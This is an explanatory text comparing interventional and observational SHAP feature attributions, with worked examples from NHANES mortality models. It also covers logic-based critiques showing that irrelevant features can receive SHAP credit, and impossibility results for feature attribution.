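Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) to forecast the risk of death, and TreeSHAP was fast enough for them to explain every forecast. Many of the survey's measurements are correlated. For example, older people tend to have higher blood pressure, and heavier people have larger waists. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares interventional and observational SHAP using a simpler model and later rounds of the survey.

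### The survey and the model

The first round, NHANES I, examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study recorded who had died by 1992. Lundberg and colleagues kept the 14,407 people who had follow-up data and the common health measurements. Of these, 4,785 had a recorded date of death before 1992. The data include 79 features for each person, including age, sex, blood test results and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading).

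Most of these people were still alive at the end of the follow-up, so their age at death is unknown. A Cox proportional hazards model is a standard way to handle this. The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among people who are still alive. The model assumes that everyone's hazard follows the same curve over time, multiplied by a personal factor, and it forecasts the logarithm of that factor. A SHAP value of +0.6 therefore multiplies a person's forecast hazard by about 1.8, and a value of −0.6 divides it by the same amount. Neither value corresponds to a fixed number of percentage points or years of life.

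Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model for this task. It has 6,765 trees with a maximum depth of four, which allows up to about 108,000 leaves. It has so many trees because each makes only a tiny correction. At the time, the SHAP software used the path-dependent method by default.

### From one person to everyone

Explaining every person's forecast gives a table with 14,407 rows and 79 columns, or about 1.1 million SHAP values. The simplest summary is a bar chart of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of its column after dropping the minus signs. With the signs kept, positive and negative values would mostly cancel, because SHAP values are measured relative to an average forecast. In the mortality model, age has by far the longest bar and sex has the second longest.

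Bars of the same length can represent very different patterns. Suppose one feature contributes +0.3 for half the population and −0.3 for the other half, while a second contributes +1.5 for one person in ten and about −0.17 for everyone else. Both have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.3. The first feature changes everyone's hazard by a factor of about 1.35, while the second has little effect on most people but multiplies the hazard of one in ten by 4.5. The bar chart also doesn't show whether high or low values of a feature raise the risk.

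The beeswarm plot shows each person's SHAP values. Each feature has a row, and each person is a dot in that row, placed further right the higher their SHAP value for the feature. Dots that would overlap are stacked, so the row is thicker where many people have similar SHAP values. The colour shows the feature's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. In the row for age, red dots lie far to the right and blue dots far to the left. In the row for sex, men are about 0.6 to the right of women, roughly the effect of seven more years of age in this model. The dots for each sex are spread out because the contribution of sex depends on a person's other features.

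Blood protein has a short bar, but in the beeswarm plot a thin line of red dots stretches far to the right. These dots represent the few people whose high blood protein greatly raises their forecast risk. Several other medical measurements have similar tails, always toward higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues' explanation is that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long. Someone who selects features by bar length might drop the measurement that matters most for a small group of patients.

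A reader of a beeswarm plot still can't follow one person from row to row. To find people with similar explanations, Lundberg and colleagues clustered the survey participants by their SHAP values instead of their raw measurements. All SHAP values are in the same units, so they didn't have to decide how many years of age count as much as one point of cholesterol. The resulting groups included people with early high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people.

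### Dependence plots and interaction values

A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, again with one dot per person. For systolic blood pressure, the SHAP value starts to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, a range where doctors already knew that risk increases. A linear model could not have shown where the climb starts, because it fits a straight line.

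Among people with a reading of 180, the SHAP value ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the hazard by between 1.2 and 1.8. Colouring the dots by age shows that age accounts for most of the spread, with high blood pressure raising the forecast more in younger people than in older ones. A partial dependence plot, an older type of chart that shows only the average forecast at each value of a feature, would not show this difference.

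Colour only suggests which other feature is involved, but SHAP interaction values measure the interaction directly. To find the interaction between blood pressure and age for one person, the software calculates the SHAP value of blood pressure twice, once with age always known and once with age always unknown. The difference is the interaction, which SHAP splits equally between the two features. With 79 features, there are 3,081 pairs for each person, so analysts usually plot only a few.

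Lundberg and colleagues used these values to split the blood pressure plot into the interaction with age and everything else. Most of the vertical spread was in the interaction, which confirmed what the colours had suggested. The beeswarm plot had shown only that men were at higher risk than women. When they plotted the interaction between age and sex, they found that the difference in forecast risk was largest at around age 60, which they thought might reflect deaths from heart disease among men.

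### What a global ranking leaves out

None of these plots measures how accurate the model is. SHAP values come from the model and the features, and the calculation doesn't use the record of who died. A feature the model relies on heavily will have a long bar even if it makes the forecasts worse.

An analyst can find features that make forecasts worse by applying SHAP to the model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, trained on one year of data and tested on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error barely changed, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the room 6 feature's contribution to the error changed from negative, meaning it improved the forecasts, to positive. The same method also found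 a real fault in the hospital's records, which were missing the type of anaesthesia for some procedures.

The ranking isn't a list of causes of death either. In the model that Chen and colleagues trained on later NHANES data, higher systolic blood pressure lowers the forecast risk, whereas in Lundberg and colleagues' model high blood pressure raises it. Both sets of SHAP values can be correct, because they describe different models. Medication, illnesses that lower blood pressure and the later model's linear form could all contribute to the negative sign, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that high blood pressure protects people.

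### Body mass index in a model that never used it

Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from the survey rounds of 1999 to 2014 to forecast whether each would die within five years. Their linear model used only age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. It left out body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. When comparing a person who died with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time. The researchers then made three beeswarm plots of the same model.

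The first plot used interventional SHAP. In a linear model, this gives each feature its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Age raised the forecast, the other three features lowered it, and BMI got exactly zero for everyone. The second plot used observational SHAP for the four features in the model and differed slightly from the first. The third used observational SHAP for all five features. BMI received credit, and the other features became relatively less important.

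The model and its forecasts were the same in all three plots. BMI gained credit because it is correlated with the features the model does use. Someone who knows only a person's BMI can guess their waist circumference, and so can better guess the model's output.

### The arithmetic of an unused feature

The simplest example of this is a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, whose output is the first, f = x₁. Suppose both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If they are also jointly normal, the best guess of x₁ from x₂ is ρx₂.

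| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |
| SHAP value of x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − ρx₂/2 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | ρx₂/2 |

The expected outputs differ only in the row where x₂ alone is known. Interventional SHAP fills in x₁ from the background data as if x₂ carried no information about it, so the expected output stays at 0. Observational SHAP estimates x₁ from x₂. If x₂ becomes known first, the expected output moves to ρx₂, and this change is credited to x₂. If x₂ becomes known second, nothing changes, because x₁ already determines the output. Averaging the two orders gives x₂ a SHAP value of ρx₂/2.

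This effect can be large. With a correlation of 0.8, a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 is not unusual. The model's output for them is 1, but observational SHAP gives 0.8 of it to x₂ and only 0.2 to x₁, which alone determines the output. Someone with x₂ = 2 would typically have x₁ = 1.6, so when x₂ is considered first, learning that x₁ is only 1 lowers the expected output.

The choice between interventional and observational SHAP also changes the global plots. With the same correlation, the mean absolute SHAP values over the population are 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ with interventional SHAP, and about 0.58 and 0.32 with observational SHAP. In a dependence plot of the observational values for x₁, people with the same x₁ would be at different heights, because the formula for x₁'s SHAP value includes x₂. A reader who interprets vertical spread as interaction would wrongly conclude that the model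 contains an interaction.

Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues simulated the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with all three features equal to 1. If the features are independent, their SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, their observational SHAP values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8, these are 2.4 and 2.6, so a reader could hardly tell that the coefficient of x₃ is 50% larger than that of x₂.

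### The case for setting the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that interventional SHAP is the right definition as well as the easier one to calculate. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Weight, waist size and illness may affect each other in the real world, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output. They therefore argue for measuring an input's effect by setting it to a chosen value and leaving the other inputs with their usual distribution.

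The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this distinction between observing and intervening central to the study of causes. We can infer something about a person's waist from seeing a high BMI, but typing a higher BMI into the computer doesn't change the waist measurement. Chen and colleagues' mortality model would return the same forecast whatever BMI we entered, so on the interventional view the only sensible SHAP value for BMI is zero.

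Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features that always agree and a model that outputs the first one. Observational SHAP gives the unused feature +¼ or −¼, the same as the feature that the model uses. They credit Sundararajan and Najmi with noticing this problem earlier in 2019, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. The result is consistent with the dummy property, by which a player who never changes anything gets nothing, because Shapley's proof applies to the value function, and learning the second feature changes the expected output in the observational value function. The property still fails for the model that the game is supposed to describe, since the second feature gets credit even though the model ignores it.

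The two groups did disagree about another property, symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. When both are 2, the first gets a SHAP value of 0.1 and the second gets 0.5, even though the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues replied that the second feature's value is rarer, so it does more to explain why this output is above average. That seems right for a method that measures distance from an average.

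If the question is how the model produced its output, the argument for setting the inputs is strong. The method's weakness is the combinations of inputs it requires.

### The case against impossible people

Interventional SHAP may combine one person's waist circumference with another person's BMI, producing an input with a very large waist and a very low BMI. Lundberg and colleagues mention a similar problem in medical records, where filling in features separately can produce a patient with anaemia and a normal red blood cell measurement. The training data contain no such patient, so the model's output there is an untested extrapolation.

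Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prefer observational SHAP because they want the value function to give the best estimate of the forecast when only some features are known. If "best" means the smallest average squared error, that estimate is the expected output given the known features. A person who knew someone's waist size would use it to guess their BMI, so a calculation that ignores the connection between the two leaves out useful information.

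The strongest evidence for this side comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to one of these numbers and the last fifteen were close to the other. They trained an isolation forest, a tree ensemble that looks for unusual cases, and it identified every outlier.

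Here the right explanation is known because the first five features make the case an outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not have the five largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the features had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level they tried. Observational SHAP had a far lower error rate. The interventional method failed because it combined some features from a "0" case with others from a "1" case. These mixtures look abnormal, so the forest often classified them as outliers before the five unusual features had been included.

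This result matters for the dispute because it is hard to dismiss with Janzing and colleagues' argument. The SHAP values described the forest's behaviour accurately, but much of that behaviour was on cases that could not occur. The isolation forest went wrong even though tree ensembles can't produce outputs as extreme as some other models can, since each tree must return one of its leaf values.

Frye and colleagues also showed that interventional SHAP can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for using sex. The second version made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people. The contribution of sex dropped to zero in the interventional global plot, but the observational plots for the two versions looked much alike. The network had apparently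 learned to get the same information from other features.

An auditor might well want to know this, but a large observational value for sex isn't proof of discrimination. If men and women differ in occupation or marital status, observational SHAP will give sex some credit in any model that uses those features. It therefore can't distinguish a model that reconstructs a person's sex from one that uses a relevant feature correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies for sex.

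In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) think both sides' objections are sound. They describe a model whose features are x₁, x₂ and their product. If x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, the product must be 6, but interventional SHAP might run the model with a product of −1. They also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on such artificial combinations, so the SHAP values don't reveal the discrimination. Observational SHAP avoids these combinations, but its results depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, as the second and third NHANES plots showed.

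### Simulations that assume the answer

Each side ran simulations in which its own method performed far better. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and compared each method's SHAP values with the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. This benchmark is the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model, so the interventional method was almost certain to do well. It matched the benchmark closely, while observational SHAP often differed from it widely. They repeated the test 1,000 times with randomly chosen features from a smartphone dataset on human movement and got a similar result.

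Aas and colleagues treated the observational values as correct and measured each method's error against them. In one test, with an XGBoost model and ten skewed features, the average error was 1.18 for both the standard interventional calculation and path-dependent TreeSHAP, and 0.20 for the best of their own methods. With a linear model and three normally distributed features, the interventional calculation did worse than all of their methods once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

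These numbers are useful once someone has decided which quantity to calculate. They show, for example, that path-dependent TreeSHAP is a poor substitute for observational SHAP. They can't help anyone choose between the two definitions, because each benchmark is based on one of them.

A test by Frye and colleagues comes closer to an independent check on what observational values mean. They predicted whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs, training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. They then used Shapley's formula to divide the gain in accuracy among the features. The result agreed with the observational values for a single forest trained on all ten features. These global values measure each feature's share of the model's accuracy, and are not mean absolute SHAP values. So when a model fits the data well, observational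 SHAP indicates how much each feature helps to predict the outcome, which describes the data more than how that particular model works.

### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and observational SHAP "true to the data", and test each idea on an applied problem.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, using records from LendingClub, a website where people lent money to each other. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten with their average values, one at a time from the top, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP, because the top ten features under observational SHAP included some that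 had little or no effect in the model.

This outcome follows from the arithmetic. In a logistic regression, a feature's interventional SHAP value on the log-odds scale is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Replacing the feature with its average removes exactly that amount, so no other ranking could lower the log-odds faster. The test illustrates well what interventional values are for, but it is not independent evidence that they are better. It also changed only the model's inputs, so it does not show whether a real applicant could make such changes or would become a safer borrower by making them.

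The second problem was to find the genes that determine how a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes but simulated the drug response, so that they would know which genes determined it. They added up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and added random noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value.

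Observational SHAP found more of the 40 true genes than interventional SHAP at every position in the ranking. Both did better than a random order, which would place about four true genes in the first hundred. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong one, interventional SHAP gives the true gene no credit, while observational SHAP gives it some. A biologist looking for candidates to test would rather have the true gene on the list, even along with several that have no effect.

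An elastic net, a linear model similar to the lasso, tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Interventional SHAP with an elastic net found about as many true genes as observational SHAP with the lasso. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for observational SHAP took six hours on a 2018 laptop. It can therefore be better to change the model than the explanation method.

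Interventional SHAP is usually the better starting point for explaining what moved a particular forecast, because that is a question about the model. The outlier experiment is a good reason to check how many of the feature combinations interventional SHAP relies on could really occur, especially when a few features are strongly correlated. Observational SHAP is better for finding which measurements carry information about mortality, regardless of which model is trained.

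Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that the value function is often the most consequential choice in SHAP and related methods. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their ten-item checklist for published studies would require researchers to state choices like this one, which many SHAP plot captions omit.

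### Estimating observational SHAP

Interventional SHAP requires only the model and some background data. Observational SHAP also requires an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. The mortality model has 79 features and therefore about 6 × 10²³ such sets, so any practical method has to rely on assumptions. The fast algorithms for trees, including FastPD from 2025, calculate interventional values and do not solve this problem.

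One option is to assume that all the features follow a joint normal distribution, although real data are often far from normal. Under this assumption, the averages and correlations in the training data are enough to work out the likely values of the unknown features, as with ρx₂ in the two-feature example. Chen and colleagues do this for linear models. They do most of the computation once, before the first explanation, so explaining each additional person is quick.

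Aas and colleagues offer an alternative that makes fewer assumptions. It compares the person whose forecast is being explained with every training case, using only the known features, and gives more similar cases more weight. It then fills in the unknown features from those cases and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight declines as cases become less similar. The estimate is unstable if the bandwidth is very small, because only a few cases count, while a very large bandwidth makes all cases count equally and gives the same result as interventional SHAP.

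When many features are known, even the closest training case may not be very similar to the case being explained. Aas and colleagues therefore got their best results on skewed data by using similar cases when up to three features were known and the normal distribution when more were known. Frye and colleagues instead train an additional model, either to generate plausible values for the unknown features or to predict the original model's output directly from incomplete inputs. The direct version is more stable but less flexible. In both versions, errors in the additional model become errors in the explanation, and a SHAP plot doesn't show them.

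### Grouping correlated features

Aas and colleagues also applied their method to a real XGBoost model that predicted mortgage defaults. Its 28 features came from a year of daily bank records and included the average, highest and lowest balance in various accounts. The interventional and observational values were close for features that were almost independent of the others, but very different for the highest balance in the checking account, which was correlated with many other features.

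Since people can't easily interpret 28 overlapping contributions, Aas and colleagues sorted the features into 12 groups by repeatedly merging the most closely related ones, based on how strongly each pair of features was correlated, regardless of sign. They then added up the SHAP values within each group. For one customer, the group that raised the forecast risk of default the most under observational SHAP lowered it the most under interventional SHAP. The right explanation for this customer was not known, but a bank could not give both.

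Adding up the SHAP values of a group of features can give a different result from treating the group as one feature from the start. Kumar and colleagues explain the difference with a duplicated feature. In the first worked example, the expected output is 5 with nothing known, 10 with only feature 1 known, 3 with only feature 2 known, and 12 with both known, so feature 1 gets 7 and feature 2 gets 0. If these expected outputs are observational, adding an exact copy of feature 2 to the dataset raises feature 1's value to about 7.67 and gives feature 2 and its copy about −0.33 each. The two duplicates then add up to about −0.67 instead of the 0 that feature 2 got alone, even though the copy contains no new information.

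If feature 2 and its copy enter the calculation as a single group, the results return to 7 and 0. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates Shapley values for groups of features in this way. Grouping also reduces the number of possible sets, from about 268 million for 28 separate features to 4,096 for 12 groups.

Grouping can also remove the disagreement between the two versions of SHAP. In the model f = x₁, putting both features in one group gives the group a contribution of x₁ under either version. If the groups are independent of each other, knowing one group's values doesn't help predict the others, so interventional and observational SHAP agree. Real groups are rarely fully independent, but the closer they are to independence, the less the choice of version matters. In the NHANES data, waist circumference and BMI could form a body-size group. The group's contribution would be easier to defend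 than the separate contributions of waist circumference and BMI, but it would no longer show that the model uses only the waist measurement.

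## Small functions in which an irrelevant input gets credit

Interventional and observational SHAP give the same values when features are independent. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that SHAP values can mislead even then, and even when software calculates them exactly. Their evidence comes mostly from yes-or-no functions small enough to check by hand.

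Suppose a function outputs 1 unless x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and all four combinations of inputs are equally likely. We want to explain the output of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The base value is 0.75. The expected output is 1 when only x₁ is known and 0.5 when only x₂ is known. So x₁ gets ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.375, and x₂ gets ½(0.5 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.125. But when x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so Huang and Marques-Silva think x₂ should get 0.

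### Values that guarantee the prediction

Their test for relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

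In the example, x₁ = 1 is sufficient by itself, but x₂ = 1 is not, because the output would be 0 if x₁ were 0. Both together are sufficient but not minimal. So x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant in this case, though the result is different in the function's other cases.

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −0.125 | +0.375 | {x₂} |
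| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | {x₁, x₂} |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.125 | +0.125 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.375 | −0.125 | {x₁} |

A relevant feature has a SHAP value of size 0.125 in the case (1, 0), and an irrelevant feature has one of the same size in the case (1, 1). So a reader can't tell from the size of a contribution whether the prediction depends on that feature in this sense.

### A relevant input that gets zero

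In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva give a function of four inputs in which a relevant feature gets 0 and an irrelevant one doesn't. Two of the inputs, x₃ and x₄, act as switches:

- If x₃ = 0, the output is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.
- If x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the output copies x₁.
- If x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, the output copies x₂.

Six of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, so the base value is 0.375. The case to explain is (0, 0, 1, 1), with an output of 0. Its two minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}, neither of which contains x₃. The output is always 0 when x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and also when x₂ is 0 and x₄ is 1.

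| Feature | Value | Relevant? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | Yes | −0.125 |
| x₂ | 0 | Yes | −0.333 |
| x₃ | 1 | No | +0.083 |
| x₄ | 1 | Yes | 0 |

Half of the inputs with x₃ = 1 give an output of 1, compared with a quarter of those with x₃ = 0, so learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output in many of the orders and never lowers it. The value for x₄ is zero because its effects cancel. If x₁ = 0 is known and x₂ isn't, learning that x₄ = 1 raises the expected output, because the function may now copy the unknown input instead of the 0. If x₂ = 0 is known and x₁ isn't, the same information lowers it by the same amount.

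In another function from the paper, an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value. The output is 1 only if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0, and it would still be 0 if x₄ were 0. Yet x₄ gets +0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. The value for x₄ is positive because the output can be 1 only when x₄ = 1, so fixing x₄ at 1 doubles the average output from 0.1875 to 0.375.

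Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with these patterns exist for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs.

### How often this happens

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs whose output varies. Each function has 16 cases.

| Pattern | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value | 99.67% |
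| An irrelevant feature has a larger SHAP value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature has 0 while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value, ignoring signs | 1.90% |

A function counts towards these percentages even if only one of its 16 cases shows the pattern. Counting cases instead of functions gives much lower figures. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 cases, or about 10%, and has the largest SHAP value in 1,664 cases, or 0.16%. The enumeration also gives every function the same weight, including many that training a model on data would never produce.

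Decision trees that other researchers had published for practical use are better evidence. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined one for diagnosing a disease from symptoms and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (20%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (17%) for the second. These cases are all the possible combinations of feature values, each counted once, so the share among real patients could be higher or lower.

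One of the diagnosis cases is a patient over five years old from a rural area, without vomiting and without petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. The patient's age guarantees the output when combined with either the rural area or the absence of vomiting. Age gets +0.36, and those other two inputs get +0.04 each. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant but gets −0.14. But in this tree, having petechiae would guarantee the same output on its own, so their absence removes one way of reaching it. A doctor weighing the evidence for and against the diagnosis might well want to see that −0.14.

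Huang and Marques-Silva also compared exact SHAP values with the shap package's estimates for models trained on six datasets. The package ranked the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases. A single swapped pair is enough for a mismatch, but more than 70% of the cases had over four pairs in the wrong order. These mismatches are errors in estimating SHAP values, whereas the four-input functions show a problem with how SHAP values are defined.

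### Two questions about the same prediction

SHAP can be defended on the grounds that −0.125 correctly answers the question it is designed to answer. Inputs with x₂ = 1 have an average output of 0.5, below the overall average of 0.75, so x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output when x₁ is unknown. Which values guarantee the output is a different question. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise list why a decision was made, how it could have changed and which inputs were most influential as separate questions. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers.

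Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this defence. They reply that an irrelevant feature is useless for changing a prediction as well as for guaranteeing it, and they prove that no minimal set of changes that alters a prediction includes one. In the case (0, 0, 1, 1), for example, changing x₂ alone alters the prediction, as does changing x₁ and x₄ together, and x₃ never needs to change. Someone who used SHAP values to decide which inputs to change or double-check could therefore start with the wrong one.

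They also point to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is less convincing, because the dummy property behind it doesn't apply to x₂, which changes the expected output when x₁ is unknown. The small functions are a good reason not to read a SHAP plot as a list of the features that determined the prediction, but they don't show that SHAP violates its own axioms.

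Sufficient sets are most useful to a reader who doubts one of the inputs. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan and the lender then learns that the applicant's reported years of employment may be wrong. The lender needs to know whether the remaining values guarantee approval, and can't determine this from the SHAP value for years of employment. A hospital deciding whether to wait for a missing test result has the same problem. But a planner who asks why next week's demand forecast is higher than usual wants a comparison with other weeks, which a sufficient set doesn't provide.

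The test needs some adjustment for numerical forecasts, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the definitions from classification to regression. Few sets of features would guarantee a forecast of exactly 2,573 bike rentals, since almost any feature the model uses might change the last digit. A guarantee that the forecast stays within 100 rentals of that number would be more useful, but the chosen margin would then affect which features count as relevant.

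The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 never appeared together in practice, the two-input function would output 1 for every real case. Under the test, x₁ would still count as relevant in the case (1, 1) because of that unseen combination. Interventional SHAP has much the same weakness with impossible people.

Finding one minimal set is fairly simple in principle. The software fixes all the features, then frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it breaks the guarantee. The result can depend on the order. In the four-input example, freeing x₁ first leads to {x₂, x₄}, while freeing x₄ first leads to {x₁, x₂}. To show that a feature is irrelevant, the software has to rule it out of every minimal set, and there can be exponentially many. This check is manageable for a single decision tree but can be extremely slow for more complex models.

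### Scores that respect relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they occur in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight on smaller sets. In the four-input example, x₂ would rank first because it is in both sets. Inputs x₁ and x₄ would tie, and x₃ would get 0. The score has no sign, so it can't show whether a value raised or lowered the forecast.

The same group later kept the Shapley approach but modified the scores, first in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and then in *The Explanation Game* (2025). According to the 2025 paper, its new definition overcomes all the limitations the group had reported. The paper also recommends giving up existing SHAP software wherever rigorous explanations are essential.

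One possible repair is to set the value function v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't, then apply Shapley's formula as before. In the two-input case (1, 1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the four-input case, x₂ gets 2/3, x₁ and x₄ get 1/6 each, and x₃ gets 0. An irrelevant feature now always gets 0, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee. But these numbers divide up the guarantee instead of the distance from the average forecast, so they don't help explain why a forecast is high.

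The original argument had a mixed reception. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage people to read the public reviews. The computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* in 2024.

### Whether Shapley's properties justify the method

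Kumar and colleagues also doubt that SHAP values measure importance, but for different reasons. Shapley's rule is unique only if we insist on all of its properties, including additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy property. Kumar and colleagues see little meaning in the sum of two games and think additivity suits models that are sums of separate effects. This objection is somewhat weaker for tree ensembles, which are sums or averages of trees, although features can still interact within each tree.

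Additive explanations are a poor fit for some models, for example one that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and each averages zero, the expected output is 0 until every value is known, so all features get equal shares. With values of 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 1.67, even though the first value is 20 times the third. An equal split may be fair, but the reader can't learn from it how the features differ.

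Kumar and colleagues also compare SHAP with research on how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP explains why the output differs from the average output, which may be a value the function never produces. In the four-input function, for example, the average is 0.375, but the output is always 0 or 1.

People are also selective about causes. Kumar and colleagues take an example from this research in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People asked why a particular beetle has long wings tend to prefer temperature as the explanation, because every long-winged beetle needs it, while neither mutation is necessary.

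The example can also be written as a small function. Suppose the temperature and the two mutations are independent and each is present half the time. The base value is then 0.375. For a beetle with the right temperature and only the first mutation, the SHAP values are +0.42 for temperature, +0.29 for the first mutation and −0.08 for the absence of the second. The only minimal sufficient set contains the temperature and the first mutation. People would name one cause, the sufficient set contains two features, and SHAP assigns nonzero values to all three. Shapley's properties don't determine which of these answers a reader wants.

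### The same SHAP value with opposite behaviour

Readers often want to know how a model's output would change if one input changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for a wide range of models, readers can't reliably infer this from SHAP values.

Three small trees show why. Each uses one feature, which is 5 in the case being explained and either below 4 or above 6 in every reference case.

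| | Forecast at 5 | Forecast at 5.7 | Forecast for all reference cases | SHAP value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 20 | 22 | 15 | +5 |
| Tree B | 20 | 18 | 15 | +5 |
| Tree C | 20 | 22 | 25 | −5 |

The feature has the same SHAP value in trees A and B, but raising it to 5.7 increases one forecast and lowers the other. Trees A and C can be identical between 4 and 6, yet the feature's SHAP values in them have opposite signs because of the reference cases, which may be far from the case being explained.

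The theorem applies to a person who sees only the SHAP values and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "the forecast rises with this feature" and "the forecast falls". For each description, the relevant probability is that of choosing it when it is true, for whichever model in the class makes this hardest. Random guessing can make these two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of using the SHAP values can make them add up to more.

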